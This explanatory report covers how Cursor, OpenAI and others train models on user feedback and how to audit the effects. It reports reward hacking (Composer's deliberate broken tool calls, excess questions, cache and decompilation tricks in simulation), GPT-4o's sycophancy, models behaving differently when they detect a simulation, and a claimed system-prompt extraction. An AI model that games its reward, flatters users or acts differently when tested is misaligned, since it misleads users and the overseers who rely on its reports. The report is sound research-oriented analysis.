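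Cursor, which SpaceX has owned since August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), makes a code editor with built-in AI models. The first model it trained on live user reactions was Tab, which suggests the next change while a programmer types. The programmer presses a key to accept a suggestion. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

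$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. Training therefore teaches the model to stay silent when its suggestion would probably be unwelcome. The model that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted 28% more of those it made. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) gives about 1.01, so programmers accepted roughly the same number of suggestions as before and had to dismiss far fewer.

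The training method adjusts the model's weights in the direction

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

where $s$ is the situation, $a$ is what the model did, and $R$ is the reward. Actions with a positive reward become more likely and those with a negative reward less likely. The average has to run over actions of the current model, so after each update Cursor needs fresh reactions to the new version. For Tab, releasing a checkpoint and collecting enough data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

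In March 2026, Cursor described applying the same approach to Composer, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. Software converts what users did into rewards, and training adjusts all the model's weights. The new checkpoint must pass automatic tests, including some based on the company's own coding work, before it goes to users. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

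Cursor reports that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and doesn't say how long an edit had to survive. The shorter delay also makes the other two figures harder to interpret, since some users may have complained less simply because they waited less. When Chai delayed its chatbot's responses by an extra second, conversations became 3% shorter although the responses were no worse.

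### What live training adds to a model

Cursor teaches Composer most of its skills before customers see it. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, explains that the model learns to reason and use tools in simulated coding sessions. Live training can't replace this stage, because nobody would use a bad model long enough to teach it anything.

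Simulation also provides more information about each task. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that supplied much of the computing infrastructure, says that a model can attempt a simulated task 16 or even 128 times, which shows how often it succeeds and which attempts are better than usual. A real user gives Cursor only one attempt. If that attempt is strange, it wastes the customer's time, while a strange attempt in simulation wastes only some computing time. He calls live training the "cherry on top", an addition to training in simulation.

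The simulated stage may well create new abilities. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows that the model's average score and its best score from several attempts at each problem both rose during that stage. If training had only made the model more consistent, the best score should have stayed roughly flat. Cursor published no such comparison for live training, and the three A/B results could all come from changes in how often Composer does things it could already do.

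### Two gaps in Cursor's reward

Live training also taught Composer two habits that Cursor didn't want. The first came from how Cursor cleaned the training data. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and some of these calls don't work. Cursor at first discarded examples with broken calls, and Composer then began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose, for example, that a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1, and that Composer fails at a certain kind of task 80% of the time. A genuine attempt then scores −0.6 on average, so training makes such attempts less likely. Broken calls have no effect on training, because Cursor discarded them. But the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1, so as genuine attempts become less likely, broken calls become more likely. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer did this "deliberately",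 but training could produce this behavior without any planning by the model. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures. In this example, a broken call would then score −1, lower than the average for a genuine attempt.

In the second case, Composer asked questions when it should have edited code. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so it could lose points for a bad edit but not for asking a question. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is unclear, but the reward didn't penalize asking too many questions, and the share of responses with edits started to fall. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward, without publishing the details.

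The simplified reward for Tab has the same feature, since showing nothing scores 0. That works well for Tab, because a programmer who gets no suggestion keeps typing. But someone who asks Composer to fix a bug and gets a needless question has to answer it before any work begins.

### Do users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward, because every step between the user's reaction and the final score can contain a gap. But they argue that the model is also more likely to get caught. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users object because they want their code to work, so each attempt to exploit the reward becomes in effect a "bug report".

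Coding suits this argument well because users can run the program, and they delete edits that don't work. Cursor also collects fresh reactions in every cycle, while Meta trained its chatbot on the scores of a reward model that had learned from older conversations. If Meta had retrained its reward model on conversations full of needless goodbyes, the model would probably have learned that most of them earned no heart. Cassano gives another reason to prefer real sessions. He says a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment, and it then tries tricks that it doesn't use in production.

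In Meta's results, the version with the most obvious reward hacking also received the most hearts from real users. Its warmer tone may have earned the extra hearts, so they don't prove that people liked the needless goodbyes. About 999 messages in 1,000 get no heart, so a user annoyed by a goodbye left the same record as a satisfied user who said nothing. Meta's own analysis linked thumbs-down ratings to people leaving, but Meta didn't include those ratings in this reward, whereas Cursor counts some complaints.

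Even so, Cursor's examples only partly support its case. Its staff found the excessive questions through monitoring, and Cursor doesn't credit user complaints. In the case of the broken tool calls, the cleaning rule had removed the sessions in which users would have been annoyed, so their reactions could not affect the reward.

Monitoring can also catch cheating in simulation, as it caught the excess of questions in live use. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program. In one, Composer used a leftover cache file to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor's monitoring tools caught both. While training Composer 2, Cursor's staff also noticed that the model had begun to leave long passages of reasoning in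 code comments or to use only the command line, and they sometimes added rewards to discourage this.

Jackson and colleagues say that improvement follows if the reward "truly captures what users want". Reward hacking occurs when the reward fails to do this. Users can object only to what they notice, and Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A program that fails to start would therefore count against it, but a security hole found a month later probably wouldn't. The students in the study by Wen's team could also run the code, but they still approved nearly half of the wrong programs that the model wrote after training.

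As coding agents take on longer tasks, Cursor expects users to give less frequent but clearer feedback, because they will be judging a finished piece of work. Clearer feedback should help with faults that show up in the result. But with fewer reactions to look at, staff will have fewer chances to notice a new habit in the model, and frequent releases mean that changes too small to fail any single test can add up.

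### Other products that learn from use

Coding tools suit this kind of training because accepting suggestions is part of using them. InfoQ (2025) reported that Windsurf, another code editor, trained its SWE-1 models on its own users' interactions. Windsurf judged the models partly by how many lines of code people accepted each day, which a model could raise by writing longer code. GitHub's *The road to better completions* uses a somewhat stricter measure for its Copilot assistant. A new model produced 20% more characters that users both accepted and kept, and users accepted its suggestions 12% more often.

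Feedback can also shape training indirectly, when people decide what it means before any of it reaches the model's weights. Cognition, which now develops Windsurf, says that feedback from production "directly drives" its training runs. For example, its engineers realised that their agent lacked efficient tools for looking up definitions in code, so they built the tools and trained the model again. Engineers' choices can still have side effects. Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that a checkpoint from Cognition's next model scored 11% higher than its predecessor on a coding benchmark, but tended to overthink and to check its own work too much.

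Smaller developers can now copy Cursor's method. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that updates a coding model each time users accept or reject its suggestions, then runs an A/B test to see whether acceptance has improved. A model could pass that test by making only safe, trivial suggestions.

Evidence about general chatbots is more limited. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a news page run by a retailer, reports that xAI was updating its Grok chatbot every week in early 2026 and that Elon Musk had asked users for feedback. xAI may have trained Grok on users' reactions, or staff may only have read the complaints.

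GitHub instead had a large reasoning model grade Copilot's suggestions about where to edit next against written criteria. GitHub staff regularly read the outputs and revise the criteria. The grader's scores aren't affected by users' habit of leaving hearts at the end of a chat, and engineers can read the rules it is supposed to follow. But the grader has to infer what the programmer wanted, which programmers already know when they reject a suggestion.

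## Company post-mortems: GPT-4o's flattery and ChatGPT's goblin habit

OpenAI has twice published an explanation of a bad habit in ChatGPT. In April 2025, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the new version flattered people. A year later, it explained why its newer models kept bringing up goblins. Most of the evidence on both cases comes from these post-mortems, OpenAI's own accounts of what went wrong.

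### Four days in April 2025

*The New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period. As Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in an A/B test. Users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

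| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases GG, the version before HH |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI rolls out HH to all users |
| 27 April | Staff decide to withdraw HH and, late that night, change ChatGPT's system prompt (the hidden instructions that come before every conversation) |
| 28 April | OpenAI begins a return to GG, which takes about 24 hours |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes its longer account |

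GPT-4o's flattery was easy to mock. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More seriously, OpenAI said the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

### The causes OpenAI named

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days. The company wrote that it had been trying to make the default personality more intuitive and had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

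According to the longer account, the update combined changes to OpenAI's use of user feedback, memory and recent data, among others. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy in combination. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It did not publish the weight it gave the ratings or explain what the primary signal measured.

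An invented example shows how changes that seem harmless separately could do this. Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a prompt flatter the user, and the existing rewards score a frank answer 0.10 higher than a flattering one. By the formula for the best policy, training at strength $b=20$ cuts flattery to 8%. Now suppose two changes each shift the gap by 0.06 in favour of flattery. With one change, frank answers still lead by 0.04 and flattery ends at 23%, well below the original 40%. With both, flattery leads by 0.02 and ends at 50%. In this example, a test for flattery would have caught the rise from 8% to 23% after the first change, but OpenAI had no such test in its release process.

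Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict users' ratings, and that GPT-4o then learned to exploit it. He argues that a model trained on several rewards always improves on the simplest one first. This is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and OpenAI has published nothing to confirm that it applied to GPT-4o. Lambert also wonders who regularly presses thumbs-up. People press thumbs-down out of frustration, but why they press thumbs-up is less obvious.

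Memory could also have contributed, because a model that has stored a user's opinions and plans has more to agree with. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Lambert points out that such effects are very hard to test for, because testers would need to invent users with realistic histories covering everything people normally do with ChatGPT.

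The system prompt may be another cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt used with the update, which included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe". If the text is genuine, some of the flattery may have come from an instruction in every conversation rather than from training. OpenAI did not list the prompt among its causes. Its late-night change to the prompt quickly reduced much of the harm, but this doesn't settle where the flattery came from, because an instruction can also suppress a habit learned in training.

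### How much of it came from the ratings?

Others have blamed the ratings more firmly than OpenAI's written accounts do. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams that examined HH's ingredients "discovered the culprit": training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. In the OpenAI Podcast's *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, and Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said that OpenAI trains the model to answer in ways that earn more thumbs-up, and that this can make it more sycophantic "if balanced incorrectly".

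OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. It could retrain HH without the new reward, keep everything else the same, and compare how often the two versions flatter people. OpenAI normally tests small changes separately before combining them, so it may already have had checkpoints suitable for this comparison.

The new reward may not explain all of the flattery, because the March version, GG, may have been flattering too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. In March, Altman and other leaders also received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. If the ratings-based reward first appeared in HH, it cannot have made GG flattering. But according to OpenAI's first account, the company regularly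 uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train its models, so ratings may have influenced GG in some other way.

OpenAI chose to release, from several candidates, the one that users preferred and returned to. That choice could have favoured flattery even without the ratings in training, much as the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments selected for delayed benefits. HH was both trained with the ratings and chosen this way, so we can't tell from its flattery how much each step contributed.

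Lambert attributes ChatGPT's flattery to a simple error in training and testing. He writes that many respected people in the field believed OpenAI had done it on purpose and changed course only because of the backlash. From his conversations with people who train model behaviour at several companies, he concludes that they aren't thinking about increasing user retention. The *Times* investigation complicates this a little, since it describes daily and weekly return rates as an important measure for ChatGPT by April 2025. A company that wants people to come back can choose a flattering version without intending to flatter them.

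### Why the tests looked good

HH did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, including those for personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with malicious users and sensitive subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also had tests for false statements and deception, but used them more to track overall progress than to block a release. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

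The A/B test could not fill this gap because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the training, so flattery could look like an improvement.

An average can also hide a problem that affects only some conversations. Lambert asks whether HH might have been a much better assistant for most purposes and bad only for personal reflection and debate. Suppose approval rises by 2 points in 90% of conversations and falls by 10 points in the other 10%. Overall approval still rises by 0.8 points, so the A/B test counts as a success. Flattery might not lower approval even in the conversations it affects.

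OpenAI wrote that some expert testers who tried HH by hand felt its behaviour was "slightly off", but that they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a channel on Slack, the workplace chat service, to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts are compatible if staff discussed the problem informally and nobody entered it in the formal test results. Even so, OpenAI describes the warning more vaguely than the employees remember it.

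OpenAI then had to decide whether to trust the good numbers or the testers' doubts. It released HH because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later said this was "the wrong call". Lambert thinks the mistake was natural for researchers, because their work trains them to trust what they can measure. He writes that with hundreds of signals to look at, it is easy to assume they cover everything important.

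### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking an update, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence against the update was testers' judgement. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try an update before release. It had expected the April update to be subtle and published little about it, so it promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations.

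In its first account, OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not promise to stop training on ratings. The change could discourage empty compliments that people enjoy once and regret later. But as Carroll and colleagues showed, a long-term reward can give a system an incentive to change what people want. A user who has come to depend on a chatbot may report being satisfied for months.

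The return to GG was also only a partial remedy. Altman had called GG too sycophantic, but OpenAI made it the default again because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions, and going back further would have lost those gains. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, but some users found it cold. OpenAI still had business reasons to prefer a model that people return to. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley warned staff that October that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, in a message that linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

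### The Nerdy personality

OpenAI had also promised to let users choose from several default personalities, so that one style wouldn't have to suit everyone. It later trained its models for this feature, and one of the personalities, called Nerdy, led to ChatGPT's goblin habit.

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), staff first measured ChatGPT's goblin habit in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem especially alarming, and mentions of goblins kept growing.

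The habit became much more obvious with GPT-5.4, and this time staff looked at which conversations contained it. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt was partly responsible, since it told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". But the published part of the prompt doesn't mention creatures, and the habit had grown from one model to the next, so staff suspected that training also contributed.

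OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to score answers containing either word higher.

Comparing answers to the same task is the right check, because the covariance explanation depends on how competing answers to one prompt differ. Still, the 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, and OpenAI did not publish how much the scores differed. The goblins could also have been a side effect of rewarding playfulness in general.

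OpenAI based the reward it describes on a product feature, not on user ratings, so the case can't show what a model learns from a thumbs-up. The case is still useful because OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so we can check whether the learned behavior also appeared without that prompt.

### How the goblins spread

The habit also spread to answers given without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked goblin and gremlin mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion. For example, if mentions rose fivefold with the prompt, from 1 in 100 answers to 5 in 100, they would also rise about fivefold without it, perhaps from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. People who had never chosen Nerdy would still see far fewer goblins than those who had.

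This looks different from the experiments by Williams and colleagues, in which a model learned to encourage harmful habits in a vulnerable 2% of users and treated the rest much as before. One possible reason is that the other users gave harmful encouragement low ratings, so training discouraged it outside the target group. OpenAI doesn't mention any reward that penalised goblins in ordinary conversations. If this explanation is right, applying a reward in only one feature won't contain what the model learns unless developers also discourage the behaviour elsewhere.

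The goblin habit probably reached later models through reused text as well. Developers often fine-tune a model on answers that an earlier model wrote. If a reward for playfulness makes goblins more common in those answers, the next model may mention them more often too. OpenAI calls this a feedback loop, although users play no part in it. Staff found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

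OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. This drop is weak evidence about the reward, because retiring the personality also ended the conversations in which most of the goblins appeared. GPT-5.5 is more informative because it launched without a Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. But its training began before staff found the cause, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it included the Nerdy reward. The increase could have come from the reward, the reused text or both.

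OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins. For future training, it removed the reward and filtered out examples containing creature words.

The goblin habit also shows a limit of one of OpenAI's main safeguards, which is rolling back an update that doesn't work. Guests on the OpenAI Podcast defended frequent releases partly because the company can do this. A rollback restores the old weights, but if developers have already added the faulty model's answers to the training data, the habit can return in the next model, as may have happened with GPT-5.5. A habit learned from user ratings could spread in the same way.

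The goblin investigation is stronger evidence about cause than either account of GPT-4o, because OpenAI compared scores for individual answers and followed the habit through training. But OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the Nerdy reward, and it said only that the evidence "suggests" the habit spread from Nerdy training.

### Changes that nobody investigates

Post-mortems like these can establish that a model changed and offer a plausible explanation of how. They can't show how often feedback changes a model in ways its developer didn't want, because a company investigates only the changes someone has noticed.

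Both habits were unusually easy to notice. People posted the most absurd flattery online, and "goblin" is a rare word that a computer can count. If GPT-5.1 had become slightly less willing to contradict people, a search for odd words would not have detected the change. Even the flattery had few critics at first. A guest on the OpenAI Podcast said only a small fraction of the most active users flagged it, and many ordinary users didn't notice.

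Some harmful changes may please the people they affect, as false beliefs did in the study by Sharma and colleagues, so the company itself has to look for the problem. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress in conversations.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported that *The New York Times* had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't measure the effect of the April update, which was live for only a few days, or of the ratings. They suggest that a company can miss serious harm for months if it isn't looking for it.

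No one can calculate a failure rate from the number of post-mortems. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, each combining many smaller changes, and explained only one in this detail. The others may have had no comparable fault, or their faults may have been harder to see. Lambert finds it impressive that such failures don't happen more often, given how little the companies know before a release, but the public record doesn't show how often they happen.

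### Did ChatGPT stop speaking Croatian?

*Lost in Translation*, an article by the translation company Ciklopea, repeats "a popular story from the AI community" that GPT stopped speaking Croatian because Croatian users voted down too many of its answers. The article gives no source, date or model version, and web searches turn up no first-hand account, so the story is unconfirmed.

Training on user ratings could steer a chatbot away from a language whose speakers rate more strictly. Suppose Croatian users give a thumbs-down to 30% of the answers they rate and English speakers to 10%, only because Croatian users are stricter. Nearly all the Croatian answers in the data come from conversations with these stricter raters, so a reward model could learn to associate Croatian text with low ratings. It would then score an English reply to a Croatian question higher than a Croatian one, and training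 would favour English. Meta's chatbots trained on heart reactions learned to say goodbye through a similar confusion between the answer and the circumstances in which people rated it.

This could happen only if the model sometimes answered Croatian questions in English during training, because otherwise the reward would have no English answers to favour. A developer could prevent the problem by comparing only ratings that the same user gave to different answers to the same question, since a strict user would be strict about both answers.

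The model might also still be able to write Croatian but do so less often. OpenAI could check by giving the same Croatian questions to versions of the model saved before and after training on the ratings, once unchanged and once with an explicit request to answer in Croatian.

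## How a developer can track what feedback data has changed

To find out whether ratings caused a chatbot to stop using Croatian, a developer would need to know which ratings came from Croatian speakers, how the reward model scored Croatian answers, and how the chatbot behaved before it was trained on the ratings. A developer that kept only the conversations and ratings can't reconstruct the rest afterwards, so it has to start tracking this information before training.

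### Recording where each signal came from

Data lineage is a record of where data came from and what happened to it. For user feedback, a useful record includes the product and feature, the language, the model version that wrote the answer, any hidden instructions the model had, and how far into the conversation the user reacted. It should also include a pseudonym that links one person's reactions without naming them.

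These details could have helped with several of the faults described in earlier sections. Recording where in the conversation each reaction came would show that hearts cluster around goodbyes. Pseudonyms let a developer compare a strict user's ratings only with that user's other ratings. The developer can also use them to cap how much any one person contributes, which would make it harder for a single user to plant false facts through votes.

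Developers also need to record what their filters remove. Cursor discarded examples with broken tool calls, and a running count might have shown them increasing as Composer learned to make broken calls. A company that trains on an earlier model's answers should also record which checkpoint wrote each answer and which rewards had shaped that checkpoint. Otherwise, a habit like mentioning goblins can persist in reused text after staff have removed the reward that caused it.

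Records that help developers investigate feedback also put users' privacy at risk. Months of conversations linked to one pseudonym can identify someone almost as well as a name, so a leak would be more damaging.

### Testing what a signal favours

Before using a reward model, a developer can check which traits it favours. One way is to take a few thousand ordinary answers, have a language model add a trait such as a goodbye to each while changing as little else as possible, and score both versions with the reward model. If the goodbye raises the score by 0.2 on average, the formula for the best policy predicts that training at strength $b=10$ will multiply the odds of a goodbye by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. Goodbyes would rise from 0.7% of answers to about 5%.

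Rewriting answers can miss traits that spread indirectly. The compliments, for example, became more common along with agreement, although they had no effect on the score. To catch such a trait, the developer has to compare answers the model wrote naturally to the same prompt, as OpenAI did in its goblin audit. The natural answers show which traits are likely to increase, and the rewritten ones help explain why.

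An average over all prompts can also hide the problem. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for a preference for agreement in three public datasets of human choices. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In votes from Chatbot Arena, people chose the more agreeable answer 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8% of the time, a gap of 8.6 points. Much of this gap was harmless because many of the claims were true. But when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims, by 2.3 points.

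The researchers did not train models on these choices, so they can't say how much sycophancy each dataset would produce. But their results show why a developer should audit its own feedback data separately for different kinds of request, and not assume that a result from another product applies.

These checks only work for traits that someone has thought to name. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a way to find traits without a list:

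1. Software converts each of two competing answers into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one list from the other.
2. A small network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 recurring features, using about four for each pair.
3. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model checks the description against new pairs.
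4. A statistical model estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, while holding length constant.

Refusing a request had the largest effect on Chatbot Arena's votes, lowering an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, though many of these refusals were correct responses to toxic requests. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered the chance by 34 points. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The mentions were mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, but a model trained on these choices might learn to avoid sustainability even when it is relevant.

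A developer can use such findings to correct the data. Movva and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the 1,000 Chatbot Arena examples where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the corrected data got 46.2% of safety comparisons right, up from 8.9% with the original data (guessing would get 25%). Its other scores barely changed.

The method's features captured only about two-thirds of what an ordinary reward model could learn about people's choices. Movva and colleagues also left out questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. The method could therefore miss a preference for convincing mistakes, like the ones that fooled evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues. It also needs pairs of answers, but most product feedback concerns only one.

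*Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit that measures personality traits in preference data, gives another reason to audit each source separately. Annotators in two datasets favoured more polite answers, but politeness made almost no difference to votes in a chatbot arena.

### Training a model without the signal

An audit can only predict what training will do. To measure a signal's effect, a developer trains a second model without it, keeping the starting checkpoint, other data, settings and number of steps the same. Comparing the two models gives the strongest evidence of cause because everything else that might have changed them affects both equally.

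Leaving ratings out of training can also change the influence of the other rewards. If ratings supply a tenth of the total reward, removing them gives the other rewards a larger share, and the comparison includes the effect of that shift. The developer can instead shuffle the ratings among the conversations, which removes only the connection between each rating and its answer. The developer should also train each version of the model several times, because two runs on identical data can differ by chance.

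Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on a small Llama model, although their rewards came from a language model that followed written criteria. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they trained one copy on criteria that emphasised it and another on criteria that favoured its opposite. The instructions for writing the criteria never mentioned sycophancy, but the supportiveness criteria rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers then counted how often each copy agreed with users when it should have corrected them.

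| Training steps | Average gap between the copies (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

At step 10, the copy trained to emphasise the value had the higher ordinal sycophancy score in 14 of the 20 pairs. If each result were a coin toss, 14 or more would occur about 6% of the time. By step 250, that copy scored higher in all 20 pairs, which would happen by chance about once in a million times. A developer who stopped at step 10 could easily have dismissed the problem.

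The measured effect also depends on the comparison. At the end, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9% with the values emphasised, 36.9% with their opposites and 37.9% with neutral criteria. Compared with neutral criteria, emphasising the values raised sycophancy by about 2 points, and emphasising their opposites lowered it by about 1. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. When they tried 20 random values, the gaps went in both directions.

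The main difficulty is the amount of computing required. If a release combines six changes, testing every combination takes 64 training runs. Leaving out one change at a time takes seven runs, but can give a different answer from adding one change at a time. In the invented example of GPT-4o's flattery, one change adds 15 percentage points by itself (from 8% to 23%) but 27 when the other change is already present (from 23% to 50%).

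Repeated releases make it harder to keep the two arms separate. If the company releases only the model trained on ratings, the next set of logs will contain reactions to that model, and the other arm will have to train on them too. To avoid this, each arm needs its own group of users, so some users will get the worse product.

Small models are cheaper to test, but Schreiber and Goldstein's results with insecure code suggest that they may not change in the same way as the large one.

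### Comparing each release with a fixed reference

Few companies will train a second model for every update. A developer can instead run the same tests on each new checkpoint and on a reference model whose weights never change. If the test set is large enough, the results can show that the two models differ, but not which change caused the difference.

Suppose the reference answers 50% of questions correctly and the new model's true rate is 48%. If each model answers its own random set of questions, the number needed per model is approximately

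$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With $p_1=0.50$ and $p_2=0.48$, the answer is about 9,800 questions.

Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the number of questions needed, because the difference between their scores comes only from questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose only the reference model is right on 6% of the test questions, and only the new model is right on 4%. The new model's score is still 2 points lower, but because the models differ on only 10% of questions, a test of about 2,000 questions is enough to detect the drop.

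| Fall from 50% | Questions per model, separate sets | Shared questions, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 | 310 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 39,000 | 7,800 |
| 0.1 points | 3.9 million | 785,000 |

The last row matters most for products that update often. Suppose every checkpoint loses 0.1 points, and the developer compares each one with its predecessor using a separate set of 9,800 questions for each model. If nothing had changed, the test would wrongly show a fall about 2.5% of the time. With the real loss, it would show a fall about 3.4% of the time, which is too small a difference for the developer to notice. Yet after 100 checkpoints, the model would have fallen from 50% to 40%.

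Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed reference solves this because the losses add up. After 20 checkpoints the gap is 2 points, which the same test has an 80% chance of detecting. At the fastest pace Jackson and colleagues describe for Cursor, one checkpoint every five hours, 20 checkpoints take about four days and 100 take about three weeks. The developer can then limit the total loss since the reference as well as the loss in any one release.

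The rest of the test has to stay fixed too. If a language model grades the answers and its supplier updates it, scores may change even though neither tested model has. The developer should then grade the reference model's answers again with the updated grader. Test questions can also leak into the training data and hide a real decline.

Running more tests produces more false alarms. With 200 tests at the 5% significance level, about ten will show a change even if nothing has changed. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by 200, but each test then needs about 2.6 times as many questions to keep the same chance of detecting a real change.

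### Testing under the conditions of the product

A large set of tests can still contain the wrong questions, as the standard sycophancy tests did for the manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained. In the insecure-code experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of its training examples. The rate was 25% when the questions included a request for code-like formatting.

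Stored information about the user can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a prompt containing a claim, either alone or after a one-paragraph profile of the invented person making it. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Because the people were invented, these figures don't measure what happens in real products. Still, a company that tests its model without memory could badly underestimate how sycophantic it is with memory switched on.

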